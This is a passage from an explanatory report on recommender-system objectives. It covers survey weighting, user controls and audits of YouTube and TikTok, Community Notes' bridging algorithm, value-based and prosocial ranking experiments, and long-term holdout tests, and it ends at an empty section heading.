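People who answer surveys differ from those who ignore them. The usual correction is the same weighting that corrects clicks for exposure, with each answer divided by the chance that this person would give one. Suppose a platform asks 10,000 heavy users, 4% of whom answer, and 10,000 light users, 1% of whom answer. In truth, 80% of heavy users and 50% of light users are satisfied, so the average is 65%. The platform gets 320 satisfied answers out of 400 from heavy users and 50 out of 100 from light users, or 74% overall. Counting each heavy user's answer 25 times and each light user's 100 times recovers the truth:

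$$\frac{320 \times 25 + 50 \times 100}{400 \times 25 + 100 \times 100} = 0.65$$

Now suppose satisfied light users are three times as likely to answer as dissatisfied ones. Then 75 of the 100 light users who answer are satisfied, and the weighted estimate is 77.5%, hardly better than the raw 79%. Weighting fails here because satisfaction affects whether people answer, even among people who look identical in the data. Bakhshi and colleagues chose weights that made those who answered resemble everyone in age, region, time on the platform and activity, but comparing people on such traits cannot detect this problem. Surveys also miss people who have already left the platform.

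TikTok trains a second model to predict who will submit an answer, and uses it to weight the first. After this correction, the chance that the first model scored a disliked video above another video rose from 74.2% to 76.6%. Among the quarter of users least likely to answer, it rose from 71% to 85.5%. The correction worked less well for complaints about sexual content. For the same quarter of users, the model predicted 74% too few complaints before the correction and 46% too few after it. The figures for this group may be noisy because its members give few answers, and they describe only those who did answer.

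### Measured benefits

In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey question to rank political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Cunningham and colleagues take the figure from leaked internal documents. The result is encouraging because misinformation fell even though the model was trained on a question that didn't mention accuracy.

Changes in the survey answers that a model was trained to predict deserve less weight than changes in behaviour it did not target. In Facebook's test of its interest model, with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%, but the model had been trained to predict these ratings. Reports and dislikes, which TikTok's survey model did not target, fell by 1.75% and 2.57% after its launch. Similarly, in the 14-day test by Bakhshi and colleagues, reported content fell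 by 1.36% and use of the "not interested" button by 2.6%.

There is little evidence on retention. Several platforms at the 2024 workshop said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention while others did not, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence. Engineers have since published a few results.

| Test | Reported effect on retention |
|---|---|
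| TikTok, improved survey model | +0.01% in long-term retention |
| Kuaishou, 7 days, two settings | +0.042% and +0.043% in 7-day lifetime |
| Platform in the Meta study, 14 days | +0.030% in sessions per user (95% interval ±0.026) |
| Facebook Reels | "Improved", with no figure |

TikTok's figure measures the gain from a better network design for the survey model, not the gain from using surveys. Kuaishou's gains are close to the 0.05% that OneRec achieved on the company's main app with a reward model, and total watch time rose by about half a percent. Li and colleagues conclude that their method brings sustained value to users, but a seven-day test can't establish that. Facebook also reports a 5.2% increase in engagement, far more than the other tests found, but doesn't say how it measured this or how uncertain the figure is.

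The choice of question may matter more for retention than the quality of the model. Bakhshi and colleagues used past behaviour and other data to predict who would come back the next day, and were right 78% of the time. Adding the person's answer about returning raised this to 83%, but adding answers about interest or "worth your time" made no significant difference. This seems to conflict with Facebook's claim that its interest model improved retention. Both could be true, since one answer about one video is weak evidence of a person's habits, while a model that reorders the whole feed could still affect them.

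Habit may also explain some of the predictive power of the answers about returning. People who open the app every day will say they are likely to return regardless of what they have just watched, which doesn't help in choosing between two videos for the same person. The model accounted for 28 days of past activity, but the answers helped most for users with little recorded history, for whom habit is hardest to rule out.

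The question also measures something closer to the company's goal than to user value. The students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok could truthfully have said they were very likely to return.

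## User controls and instructions in words

A *user control* is a setting or button that directly changes what the user will be shown. Using one gives the platform an instruction, while a survey answer is data that the platform decides how to use, and engagement is behaviour. Suppose someone watches the quarrel clip to the end, says in a survey that it wasn't worth their time, and presses "not interested". If the platform then shows them another quarrel, it has disregarded a request, whereas a platform that had only the watch time would have made a bad guess.

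The categories overlap in practice. Cunningham and colleagues count a like as engagement because it doesn't directly change the feed, but they count a report as a control even though filing one may not affect what the user sees later. Platforms have used the words "see more" and "see less" for both surveys and controls. X's value model predicts who will press "not interested", so one user's instruction is also training data for other people's feeds.

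### Kinds of control

| Control | What the user decides | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Follow, mute or block | Which accounts appear | Covers sources, not subjects |
| "Not interested" | That one item was unwelcome | The platform has to guess what was wrong with it |
| Topic lists and sliders | How much of each subject to see | Only subjects on the list |
| Choice of feed | Ranked or newest first, for example | Few options, all designed by the platform |
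| Choice of third-party algorithm | Who does the ranking | The user has to find and trust an outside developer |
| Written request | Anything the user can put into words | The platform has to interpret it |

The best-known example of third-party algorithms is on the social network Bluesky, where an outside developer's server selects and orders the posts and Bluesky's app displays them. Users can choose a developer whose aims are close to their own, but that developer still has to work out which of a thousand cooking posts a particular person would want.

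### Usage and defaults

On most platforms in the 2024 workshop, only a few percent of users used any control other than following. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2022 estimate that between 1% and 10% of Twitter users had opted out of the algorithmic feed. One platform increased participation as much as tenfold through design changes such as prompts and more visible buttons.

Defaults matter even more. A 2021 internal Meta document, quoted in a lawsuit by Massachusetts, compared two versions of a setting that hides like counts. Only 0.72% of users hid the counts when they had to opt in, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 34% of people keep either default, so their inaction is weak evidence of what they want. But 65% turned the counts back on, which shows that people will change a setting when they notice it and care enough.

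Many people don't know the controls exist. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, surveyed 300 American adults and weighted the answers to represent YouTube's adult users. About 44% had not known about the "Not interested" button, and 65% had not known about "Don't recommend channel". Among people who knew about "Not interested" and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it to try to avoid them. This is compatible with the low figures from the workshop, because the survey counted people who had pressed the button only once, even years ago.

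### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, tested YouTube's controls for Mozilla. Between December 2021 and June 2022, 22,722 volunteers used a browser extension that could add a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's recommendations. The extension randomly assigned each person to one of six groups. In four groups, the button sent YouTube a dislike, a "not interested", a "don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the watch history. In the fifth group the button did nothing, and the sixth group had no button. The study needed the fifth group because people who reject a video may also stop watching similar ones, which would change their recommendations whether or not the button worked.

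The researchers paired each rejected video with videos YouTube recommended to the same person afterward. Research assistants judged 44,434 of these pairs and called a recommendation bad if it resembled the rejected video. With the dummy button, 39% of recommendations were bad, compared with 35% for dislike or "not interested" and 28% for removal from the history (Tubefilter, 2022). Viewers would normally see a lower rate, because Mozilla describes these pairs as high-risk. The relative reductions in the middle column of the table below are more informative.

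According to 9to5Google, YouTube replied that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because filtering them could create echo chambers. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* also accepts that one button press perhaps shouldn't suppress a whole topic, and that what people watch later may justify similar recommendations. The low percentages therefore partly reflect a strict standard. But users seem to have shared that standard, and many told Mozilla that the buttons changed nothing.

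### Audits with automated accounts

Liu and colleagues tested the same controls in August 2022 with 140 automated accounts. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics or antitheism, and then repeated one action up to 40 times.

| Control | Mozilla: bad recommendations prevented | Liu and colleagues: fall in the topic's share of the homepage |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
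| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike a recommended video | 12% | 30% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

"Not interested" was the least effective control in Mozilla's study but the most effective in Liu and colleagues' study. Repetition probably explains much of the difference. The 6,147 Mozilla participants who rejected any videos rejected about five each, while an automated account in the other study could press the button 40 times in a row without watching anything on the topic in between. An automated account that removed 40 videos from its history erased everything it had watched on the topic. Mozilla's data also included recommendations shown beside a playing video, where Liu and colleagues found no significant effect from any control. Liu and colleagues' percentages are rough because they come from five accounts per control and topic, with ten homepage recommendations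 per account.

"Don't recommend channel" made the rejected channels almost disappear, but other channels on the same topic still filled 16% to 24% of the homepage.

TikTok relies heavily on watching behaviour, so it is a harder test of whether an instruction can override behaviour. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran automated accounts on TikTok's mobile app. They trained an account to receive many videos on one topic, then copied its viewing history to new accounts, so that accounts with the same past could behave differently. In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure was close to the share for an account with no known interests.

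Kaplan and colleagues then tested whether a topic returned if an account went back to watching videos about it. They ran the experiment five times for each of three topics and counted a relapse when the account got significantly more videos on the topic than an account that kept rejecting them.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
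| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

An explicit instruction therefore had a longer-lasting effect than skipping, but later behaviour sometimes overrode it. The automated accounts were unusually consistent and had only one interest, so the rates for real users could be quite different. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), which repeated earlier audits after three years, found that results had changed significantly and depended strongly on the setup. In some setups, TikTok may have ignored the accounts' explicit actions.

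### Learning from rare negative feedback

A control that few people use can still improve everyone's feed if a model learns to predict when people would use it. Cunningham and colleagues describe a 2022 Facebook analysis in which negative reactions were about 0.5% as common as positive ones. Facebook trained a model on light negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post, and used its predictions in ranking. "Worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3%, and ratings for helping people understand political issues rose by 3.9%. Viral inflammatory content became 8% to 10% less common.

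The model had not been trained on these survey questions, which makes the gains more convincing. However, a user's feedback no longer works as an instruction once the model applies it to other people, who may have liked the posts. Some users also report or block to influence what others see, so platforms have capped the effect of these signals.

### Requests in ordinary language

Since late 2025, several platforms have let people describe the feed they want. In December 2025, Instagram launched "Your Algorithm" for Reels, which shows users a summary of their top interests and lets them type in topics (Arab News, *Instagram users given new algorithm controls*, 2025). X and YouTube had introduced similar features first, according to Tubefilter. Instagram extended the controls to its main feed in June 2026, but users could not ask for more posts from accounts they follow (Bell, *You can personalize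 your Instagram algorithm now*, 2026). Facebook followed in October with a chatbot prompt for adding or removing interests (Hutchinson, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, 2026).

On Threads, Meta's text-based network, users can write a public post that begins "Dear Algo", followed by what they want to see more or less of. The change lasts three days, according to Social Media Today's *Threads Expands Manual Algorithm Control Option*. That suits someone avoiding spoilers for a television series but is little help to someone trying to give up betting. Other users can see the request and repost it to apply it to their own feeds, as The Indian Express' *No more menu diving* describes. People may therefore avoid making requests they would find embarrassing, such as one for fewer dieting videos.

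A language model can turn a request into a ranking in three steps. It first converts the sentence into a list of topics, each marked as wanted or unwanted. It then checks which candidate items match. Finally, the system either removes the unwanted matches or adjusts their scores:

$$\text{new score}(i) = \text{old score}(i) + \lambda \, m(i)$$

Here $m(i)$ is 1 if the item matches something the user wants, −1 if it matches something unwanted, and 0 otherwise. The platform chooses $\lambda$, the weight given to the request. In the invented feed ranked by expected watch time, the quarrel scores 18, the cooking lesson 15 and the friend's photo 2. If a user asks for "more cooking, fewer arguments" and $\lambda = 10$, the scores become 8, 25 and 2, so the lesson moves to the top.

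Suppose the user keeps watching arguments, and the predicted watch time for the next one rises to 40 seconds. Its new score is 30, and it returns to the top even though the request still applies. A filter would prevent this, but it would also remove anything the model wrongly labelled an argument. Neither method can recommend cooking videos if the system gathered none as candidates.

Matching videos to an instruction can also go wrong. Kaplan and colleagues had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo identify cooking videos from descriptions, hashtags and other text, and compared its answers with those of four people. Its cooking labels were correct about 97% of the time, but it missed 21% of the cooking videos, which a filter meant to block them would let through. Newer models would probably do better, especially if they could also process the video itself.

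The experiments by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues show that users' choices can change a ranking, but not that people are better off as a result. The workshop participants expected low use to remain a problem with written requests, because most people already ignore buttons and writing a sentence takes more effort than pressing one.

### How far control solves the preference problem

One argument for control is that people have a claim to decide what they look at, even if a model can predict what they would click. Engadget reports that some of Mozilla's participants watched YouTube while logged out or through a VPN (a service that hides the user's location) to avoid unwanted recommendations, so at least some people want this control badly. Control may also help people follow their considered preferences over their impulses, because they can give an instruction at a calm moment and have it apply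 later. The screen-time limits that Allcott and colleagues tested worked this way.

Controls are more direct evidence of intent than most engagement, because pressing "not interested" has fewer possible explanations than skipping a video. Workshop participants said that negative controls can be as useful as social engagement for predicting survey answers.

But satisfaction with a control doesn't prove that it works. Feng, Ibrahim and Yoo, in *Probing the Ethical Boundaries of Personalization*, cite research in which people given controls were more satisfied even when the controls had no effect on the output. Social Media Today argues that tools such as "Dear Algo" are valuable mainly because they reassure users, since most people will not use them consistently. To find out whether its control does more than reassure, a platform would need to compare it with a dummy version, as Mozilla did.

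If someone rejects betting videos in March and watches them in June, the platform can't tell from its log whether they have changed their mind or relapsed into a habit they wanted help avoiding. Giving priority to recent behaviour defeats the purpose of the instruction if they have relapsed, while enforcing the instruction forever frustrates them if they have changed their mind. The platform could ask whether the request still stands, but that adds another question for users, who mostly ignore them.

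Users also can't ask for things they don't know exist. In the model by Besbes and colleagues, fans of niche items would have to see one before they could request more. And people often know the result they want without knowing which items would produce it. "Show me videos I'll be glad I watched" is a clear instruction, but to follow it the platform has to predict user value, and its evidence for that is still mostly clicks, watch time and a few survey answers.

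## Ranking for quality, shared approval and well-being

Clicks, survey answers and written requests all record what one person wants to see. A feed can satisfy that person and still spread a false rumour. In the Twitter audit, ranking by readers' own wishes made the tweets they saw less partisan, but mainly by removing tweets from their political opponents. Some rankers therefore add an objective based on other people's judgement instead of the viewer's own reaction. This can be a quality score, approval from people who usually disagree, or a score for a named value such as caring.

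### Quality scores

A quality score rates an item independently of who views it. Staff, outside experts or paid raters judge some items, and a model often extends their judgements to items they never saw. Examples include a list of credible news sources and Google Jigsaw's Perspective API, which scores text for traits such as insult and "toxicity".

Suppose the quarrel clip in the invented feed has a quality score of −1, the other items have 0, and the platform gives quality a weight of 5. The clip's score falls from 18 to 13 for every viewer, and the cooking lesson moves to the top. A survey term would have kept the clip high for the minority who find it worth their time. Adding a quality term doesn't have to drive users away, since Cunningham and colleagues report that quality scores can raise retention in long tests.

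Rankings can also use traits that people value. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* (2024) found that ranking comments by such traits made them seem more respectful, trustworthy and interesting. But a classifier may detect something other than the trait it is named after. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe dropping a "nuance" classifier because it mostly detected comment length. They also dropped classifiers for profanity and flirtation because these flagged too much constructive writing.

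### How Community Notes finds shared approval

*Bridging-based ranking* favours items approved by people who usually disagree. Users judge the items, although the designers decide how to measure disagreement. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, which began in 2021 as Twitter's Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes correcting or explaining misleading posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and an algorithm selects which notes everybody sees.

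At first, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", so a large group of like-minded raters could publish whatever it liked. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which uses the same matrix factorization as the Netflix Prize. With 1 for a helpful rating and 0 for an unhelpful one, the predicted rating of note $n$ by rater $u$ is

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

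Here $\mu$ is a constant and $i_u$ is the rater's general leniency. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a single viewpoint axis, so their product is positive when both lean the same way. The note term $i_n$ is the helpfulness left after the model accounts for lenient raters and shared viewpoints. A film recommender would use the whole prediction to choose films for each user, but Community Notes uses only $i_n$, so each note has one score for everyone. X shows the note if $i_n$ is at least 0.40 and labels it "not helpful" if $i_n$ is −0.08 or lower. Notes with scores in between need more ratings.

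*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that the model learns whichever viewpoints best account for the differences in how people vote. It receives no labels for who is liberal or conservative.

In an invented example, 90 raters belong to camp A, with a viewpoint of +1, and 10 belong to camp B, with −1. The constant and the leniency term add up to 0.3 for everyone. If a share $a$ of camp A and a share $b$ of camp B find a note helpful, the model fits both shares exactly when

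$$i_n = \frac{a+b}{2} - 0.3, \qquad f_n = \frac{a-b}{2}$$

| Note | Helpful in camp A | Helpful in camp B | Helpful overall | Note term $i_n$ | Viewpoint $f_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan jab | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Sourced correction | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.5 | 0 |

The 84% rule would publish the jab and hold back the correction, while the note term $i_n$ does the opposite. Camp A's extra members don't affect $i_n$, because it depends on the average of the two camps' shares.

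If only camp A has rated the jab, the ratings determine only the sum $i_n + f_n = 0.7$, which many pairs of numbers satisfy. Training penalizes large values, with a weight of 0.15 on the square of $i_n$ and 0.03 on the square of $f_n$. The penalty is smallest when $f_n$ is five times $i_n$, so $i_n$ is about 0.12 and $f_n$ about 0.58. Unanimous approval from one side therefore leaves the note far below 0.40.

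The system then refits the model with fewer raters. In the 2022 version, it kept only raters whose early ratings matched the provisional results at least 66% of the time. This test and a similar one for note writers removed about half of all raters and ratings. The filter excludes careless raters, but also people who often dissent and are right. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) points out that the results therefore affect which contributors have influence as well as which notes appear.

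The core model has changed little. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the same penalties and thresholds. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) lists X's additions to it, including separate models for topics and groups of raters and a rule that $f_n$ must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The model still represents viewpoint on a single axis, so agreement across that axis could hide a division along another, such as religion or nationality. In the early American data, adding a second dimension reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073, but the reduction may be larger in other countries.

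### What the notes achieve

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the notes in surveys of its users. In December 2021, people who saw a note chosen by matrix factorization were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the figure was 22%. The researchers had used this survey to select the algorithm, so the 41% figure is probably too high. In a second survey in April 2022, with newer notes, the reduction was 26%. In a separate randomized test during normal use, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the tweets.

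The notes changed readers' agreement with a tweet's claim but had no clear effect on whether they called the tweet accurate. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that readers accepted the factual correction but still felt that the tweet expressed a larger truth.

Approval was also uneven under the bridging algorithm. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. The algorithm still narrowed the gap, raising perceived helpfulness over the baseline methods by about 10 percentage points among Republicans and 3 among Democrats.

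A common objection is that shared approval favours bland content, and the notes published before the 2024 US election support it. Poynter (2024) reports that fewer than 6% of about 15,000 notes reached helpful status in the last three days before the election. Only about 13% of all notes concerned the election, and the top-rated public ones dealt with questions such as whether French has a word for "toes". A true note stays hidden if one camp rejects it, so the absence of a note is weak evidence that a post is accurate.

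Wojcik and colleagues accepted missing some good notes because they thought publishing a bad one was worse. That seems reasonable for official-looking corrections, but it would be a poor rule for a whole feed, where it could remove niche items that a few people love. A platform could avoid this by making shared approval one of many ranking factors, or by applying it only to political posts.

Slowness is another weakness of community notes. Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts that receive* (2026) cites a May 2026 study of 237,180 noted posts and their reposts. The study found that notes generally reduce a post's spread once they appear, but often appear after the post's most viral stage. Musk announced in July that X would send a direct message to people who had interacted with a post that later received a correction. Meta adopted community notes in 2025 when it ended its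 American fact-checking programme.

X now uses AI to produce more Community Notes. Eight bots write half of them, according to reporting listed in Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*. Human raters still decide which notes appear, as Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes*. Their June 2026 evaluation found that AI notes complement human ones, though some of these researchers also helped build the original algorithm.

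A bot is allowed to submit more notes if raters have approved more of its earlier ones. This rewards its developers for winning approval, which usually requires accuracy but is not the same as accuracy. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, by the developer of one such bot, reports that even an accurate and neutrally worded correction may go unpublished.

### Scoring posts for human values

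A ranker can also favour posts that express particular values. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used the 19 basic values of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged them in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as caring and dependability, have similar motives, while values on opposite sides, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict. GPT-4o, a language model, scored how strongly each post on a user's X feed expressed each value, from 0 to 6. The user gave each value a weight from −1 to 1. With $v_{ik}$ as the label of post $i$ for value $k$ and $w_k$ as the weight,

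$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} w_k\, v_{ik}$$

Suppose a user sets caring to 1, achievement to 0.5, dominance to −1 and everything else to 0. A post about a colleague's prize, with labels of 2 for caring, 4 for achievement and 1 for dominance, scores 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. A post about a neighbour's recovery, with 4 for caring, scores 4, so it ranks first.

Users could usually recognize a feed reranked by their values. In their first experiment, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues showed participants two versions of their own feed, one in X's order and one ranked by a value important to them. Participants identified the value-ranked feed in 76% of trials, against 50% by chance. They recognized feeds ranked by caring about 90% of the time, but feeds ranked by "interpersonal conformity" (avoiding upsetting others) only 47% of the time. In the second experiment, participants set the weights themselves.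 They recognized their feed in 73% of trials if they had changed one weight and 62% if they had changed more.

People's settings were only moderately correlated with the values they held (0.39 on average), so a platform can't simply rank posts by users' answers to a personality questionnaire. The order of posts in these feeds was almost unrelated to X's order, which Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take as a sign that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. This inference seems too strong, because sorting by any trait unrelated to engagement would give a similar result, and because X had already selected all of these posts for the user.

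The labels are another weak point. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 people label the values in 5,211 posts and found low agreement among the labellers. Everyone who labelled a post saying that not every disability is visible thought it expressed concern for all people, and nobody thought it expressed tradition, but they disagreed substantially about whether it expressed humility. A standard language model agreed with individual people even less than people agreed with one another.

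This is compatible with a check by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, in which GPT-4o's labels were slightly closer to the average human label than a single person's were (an average error of 0.95 compared with 1.07). A model may come close to the average of several readers and still misjudge what any one of them sees. In the example, a user who sees more kindness in the prize post might rate it 4 for caring. Its score would then be 5, and it should have come first. When Epstein and colleagues adapted a model to each person using a few of that person's own labels, it predicted that person's labels better than other people's labels did.

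Sliders let users set the weights themselves, but a platform or a government could use the same method to impose its values on everyone, a risk that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge. How all the affected groups could define these values together is an open problem, according to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, an earlier review by Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022).

Defenders of value-based ranking reply that engagement ranking isn't neutral either. In the X feeds that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues analysed, posts expressed pleasure and novelty far more strongly than concern for others. That may partly reflect what people post. Even if ranking causes the imbalance, a platform that deliberately tries to change its users' attitudes needs a better justification than one that favours some values as a side effect.

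### Experiments on political hostility

Several research teams have nevertheless tried to change attitudes, mainly to reduce hostility between American Democrats and Republicans. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), Jia, Lam and colleagues scored posts for anti-democratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence, and showed 1,380 partisans a simulated feed. Moving the high-scoring posts down reduced hostility toward the other party by about 0.25 standard deviations, without a measurable loss of engagement. A second experiment with labels from a language model had a similar result, but reading a simulated feed once is very different from using social media every day.

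Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested the idea on real X feeds in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) describes their method, a browser extension that captures the posts a platform sends, rescores them with a separate model, and displays the new order, so researchers don't need the platform's cooperation. For ten days, the team moved posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or partisan animosity up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people. Stray and colleagues give the reduction in polarization as 2.1 degrees on a "feeling thermometer", which runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

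For the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to change the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of desktop users from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group or one of five rankers. A panel of experts helped choose three of the rankers from competition entries, and the researchers picked the other two.

| Ranker | What it did | Effect on polarization |
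|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts with traits such as compassion and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts about public issues with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | Not significant |
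| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 SD |

Despite their names, the first two rankers used quality scores, because Perspective's classifiers rate the text and not who approves of it. Only Diverse Approval was bridging-based in the sense used for Community Notes, and it used a language model to predict what both parties would like.

Across all five rankers, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with the gap's long-term growth in the United States, about 0.6 degrees a year, so the change would undo about two and a half years of growth. The effect on any one person is still tiny. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random treated person would be less polarized than a random person in the control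 group 50.8% of the time. Part of the change also came from people feeling cooler toward their own party, which some may not consider an improvement.

The study had ten main outcomes. Even if none had changed, independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. The polarization result is more believable than this rate suggests, because the estimates for all five rankers were in the same direction and the experiment on X had found a similar effect. In earlier experiments with Meta, researchers switched users to chronological feeds, removed reshares or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, and polarization did not change. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that these interventions added the wrong material, since showing more posts from the other side does not necessarily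 mean showing more conciliatory ones.

A platform might produce larger effects than an extension can. The experiment did not include phones, where most people use social media, and it gave politicians and journalists no reason to change what they post. Some of the team are now building similar feeds for Bluesky. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* reports an eight-week Bluesky experiment with 2,000 partisans. A feed that gave less weight to extreme users reduced exposure to hostile and moralizing posts and gave people a more accurate idea of how others think political discussion should work.

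### Costs to platforms and users

Such rankers had mixed effects on use in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, though platforms may fear that they drive people away. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, a difference Stray and colleagues can't explain. They conclude that platforms do not always have to choose between what is good for society and what is good for business. The result on X supports this for time spent on a desktop computer, though not necessarily for advertising revenue or retention. But Diverse Approval, the ranker closest to Community Notes, significantly reduced time on X.

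The users' own reports are more troubling, because an index of good and bad experiences on the platforms worsened by 0.038 standard deviations overall. The decline was 0.068 for Add News, which had the largest estimated effect on polarization, and 0.064 for Challenging Stereotypes. These rankers replaced or interrupted posts that people may have valued, and political news can be unpleasant to read. A society might reasonably accept this decline in exchange for less hostility, but the platform would then be putting a public goal ahead of its users' experience. The ranker that raised constructive posts and lowered toxic ones reduced polarization without a significant decline in user experience, so this trade-off may be avoidable.

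None of this made people measurably happier. Stray and colleagues found no effect on a standard questionnaire that asks how often people have felt cheerful, calm, active and rested. Cunningham and colleagues also report that ranking changes seldom affect well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. This is unsurprising, since even the people whom Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid to leave Facebook felt only slightly better. The null result from Stray and colleagues doesn't rule out a small benefit or harm, because a simple comparison would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations.

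Well-being, like retention, is hard to use as a ranking objective because it is measured for each person over weeks, while ranking requires a score for each post. These experiments haven't shown that any of the scores tested predicts well-being.

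## Measuring long-term effects with surrogates and holdouts

A platform can't use retention and well-being to order individual posts, but it can use them to judge a new ranking after testing it on some users. Judging a ranking this way takes months, while most launch tests last a week or two. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a one-day workshop on this problem with experts from 15 platforms and four universities.

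### Why a two-week test can mislead

People often react to a change simply because it is new. In a Pinterest experiment with notification badges, the gain in daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5%. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) explains that people can instead use a feature more as they get to know it.

Habits change slowly, and workshop participants said that a ranking change on social media takes around a month to reach half of its final effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size along an exponential curve, it reaches 28% of that size after two weeks and 88% after three months. A two-week test of a change that eventually adds 0.1% would then show a gain of about 0.03%, which may be too small to distinguish from zero.

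Dissatisfied users may also take months to stop using an app, by which time the test is over. Some people never enter the test. Someone who opens the app at random about once a month has a 37% chance of appearing in a two-week experiment, so the results mostly describe heavy users.

### When the long-term result reverses

YouTube once demoted videos it considered "trashy" or tabloid-like. Three weeks later, watch time was down 0.5%, and a team judging the change by watch time alone would have dropped it at that point. By three months, watch time had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. Cunningham and colleagues take this account from a 2017 book by John Doerr, which quotes YouTube's Cristos Goodrow.

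Facebook ran the reverse experiment, giving a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality terms. It called this the "minimal integrity holdout". Removing the terms against clickbait and "ad farms" made the biggest difference. After one month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions. After two years they were less active than users with the normal ranking. The one-month result comes from a leaked internal document, and the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz.

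Cunningham and colleagues give no margin of error for either of the later results. Facebook presumably kept changing its normal ranking during those two years, so the final comparison may include quality terms that it added after the experiment began. Still, both cases fit the explanation that people click on poor content but gradually lose interest in a feed full of it. Sigerson and colleagues list two similar cases. When Facebook sent people only the notifications it considered relevant, time spent fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people first put more effort into rewording their queries and then came back less often.

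Most workshop participants thought such reversals were rare but overrepresented in publications because they are interesting. Microsoft's researchers reported in 2012 that they couldn't find any experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. But participants named changes to content quality as one of the main exceptions, along with aggressive monetization in games and some pricing tests. Short tests are therefore least reliable for changes meant to serve users better. Companies also tend to stop tests with very large effects early, so nobody knows how those effects would have developed.

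### Long-running chronological holdouts

Several platforms have kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years. These users spend substantially less time on the platform and return less often, and the difference persists. In a Facebook test from 2018, time spent had fallen 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. Users in Twitter's chronological holdout, which began in 2016, had about 38% fewer impressions a day than other users.

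This is good evidence that the retention advantage of ranked feeds is more than a novelty effect. It is weaker evidence for engagement as an objective, because the normal rankings also included many terms besides engagement, and the "chronological" feeds usually had some quality filters and diversity rules.

Holdouts require engineers to maintain an old system, and some users miss out on improvements. A holdout from all of a team's changes also can't show which change mattered. The Knight-Georgetown Institute nevertheless wants platforms to continuously run holdouts of at least 12 months, publish the aggregate results and let independent auditors check them. Outside researchers can learn from holdouts too. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes using a Facebook holdout as a nine-year experiment on advertising.

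### Learned ad blindness

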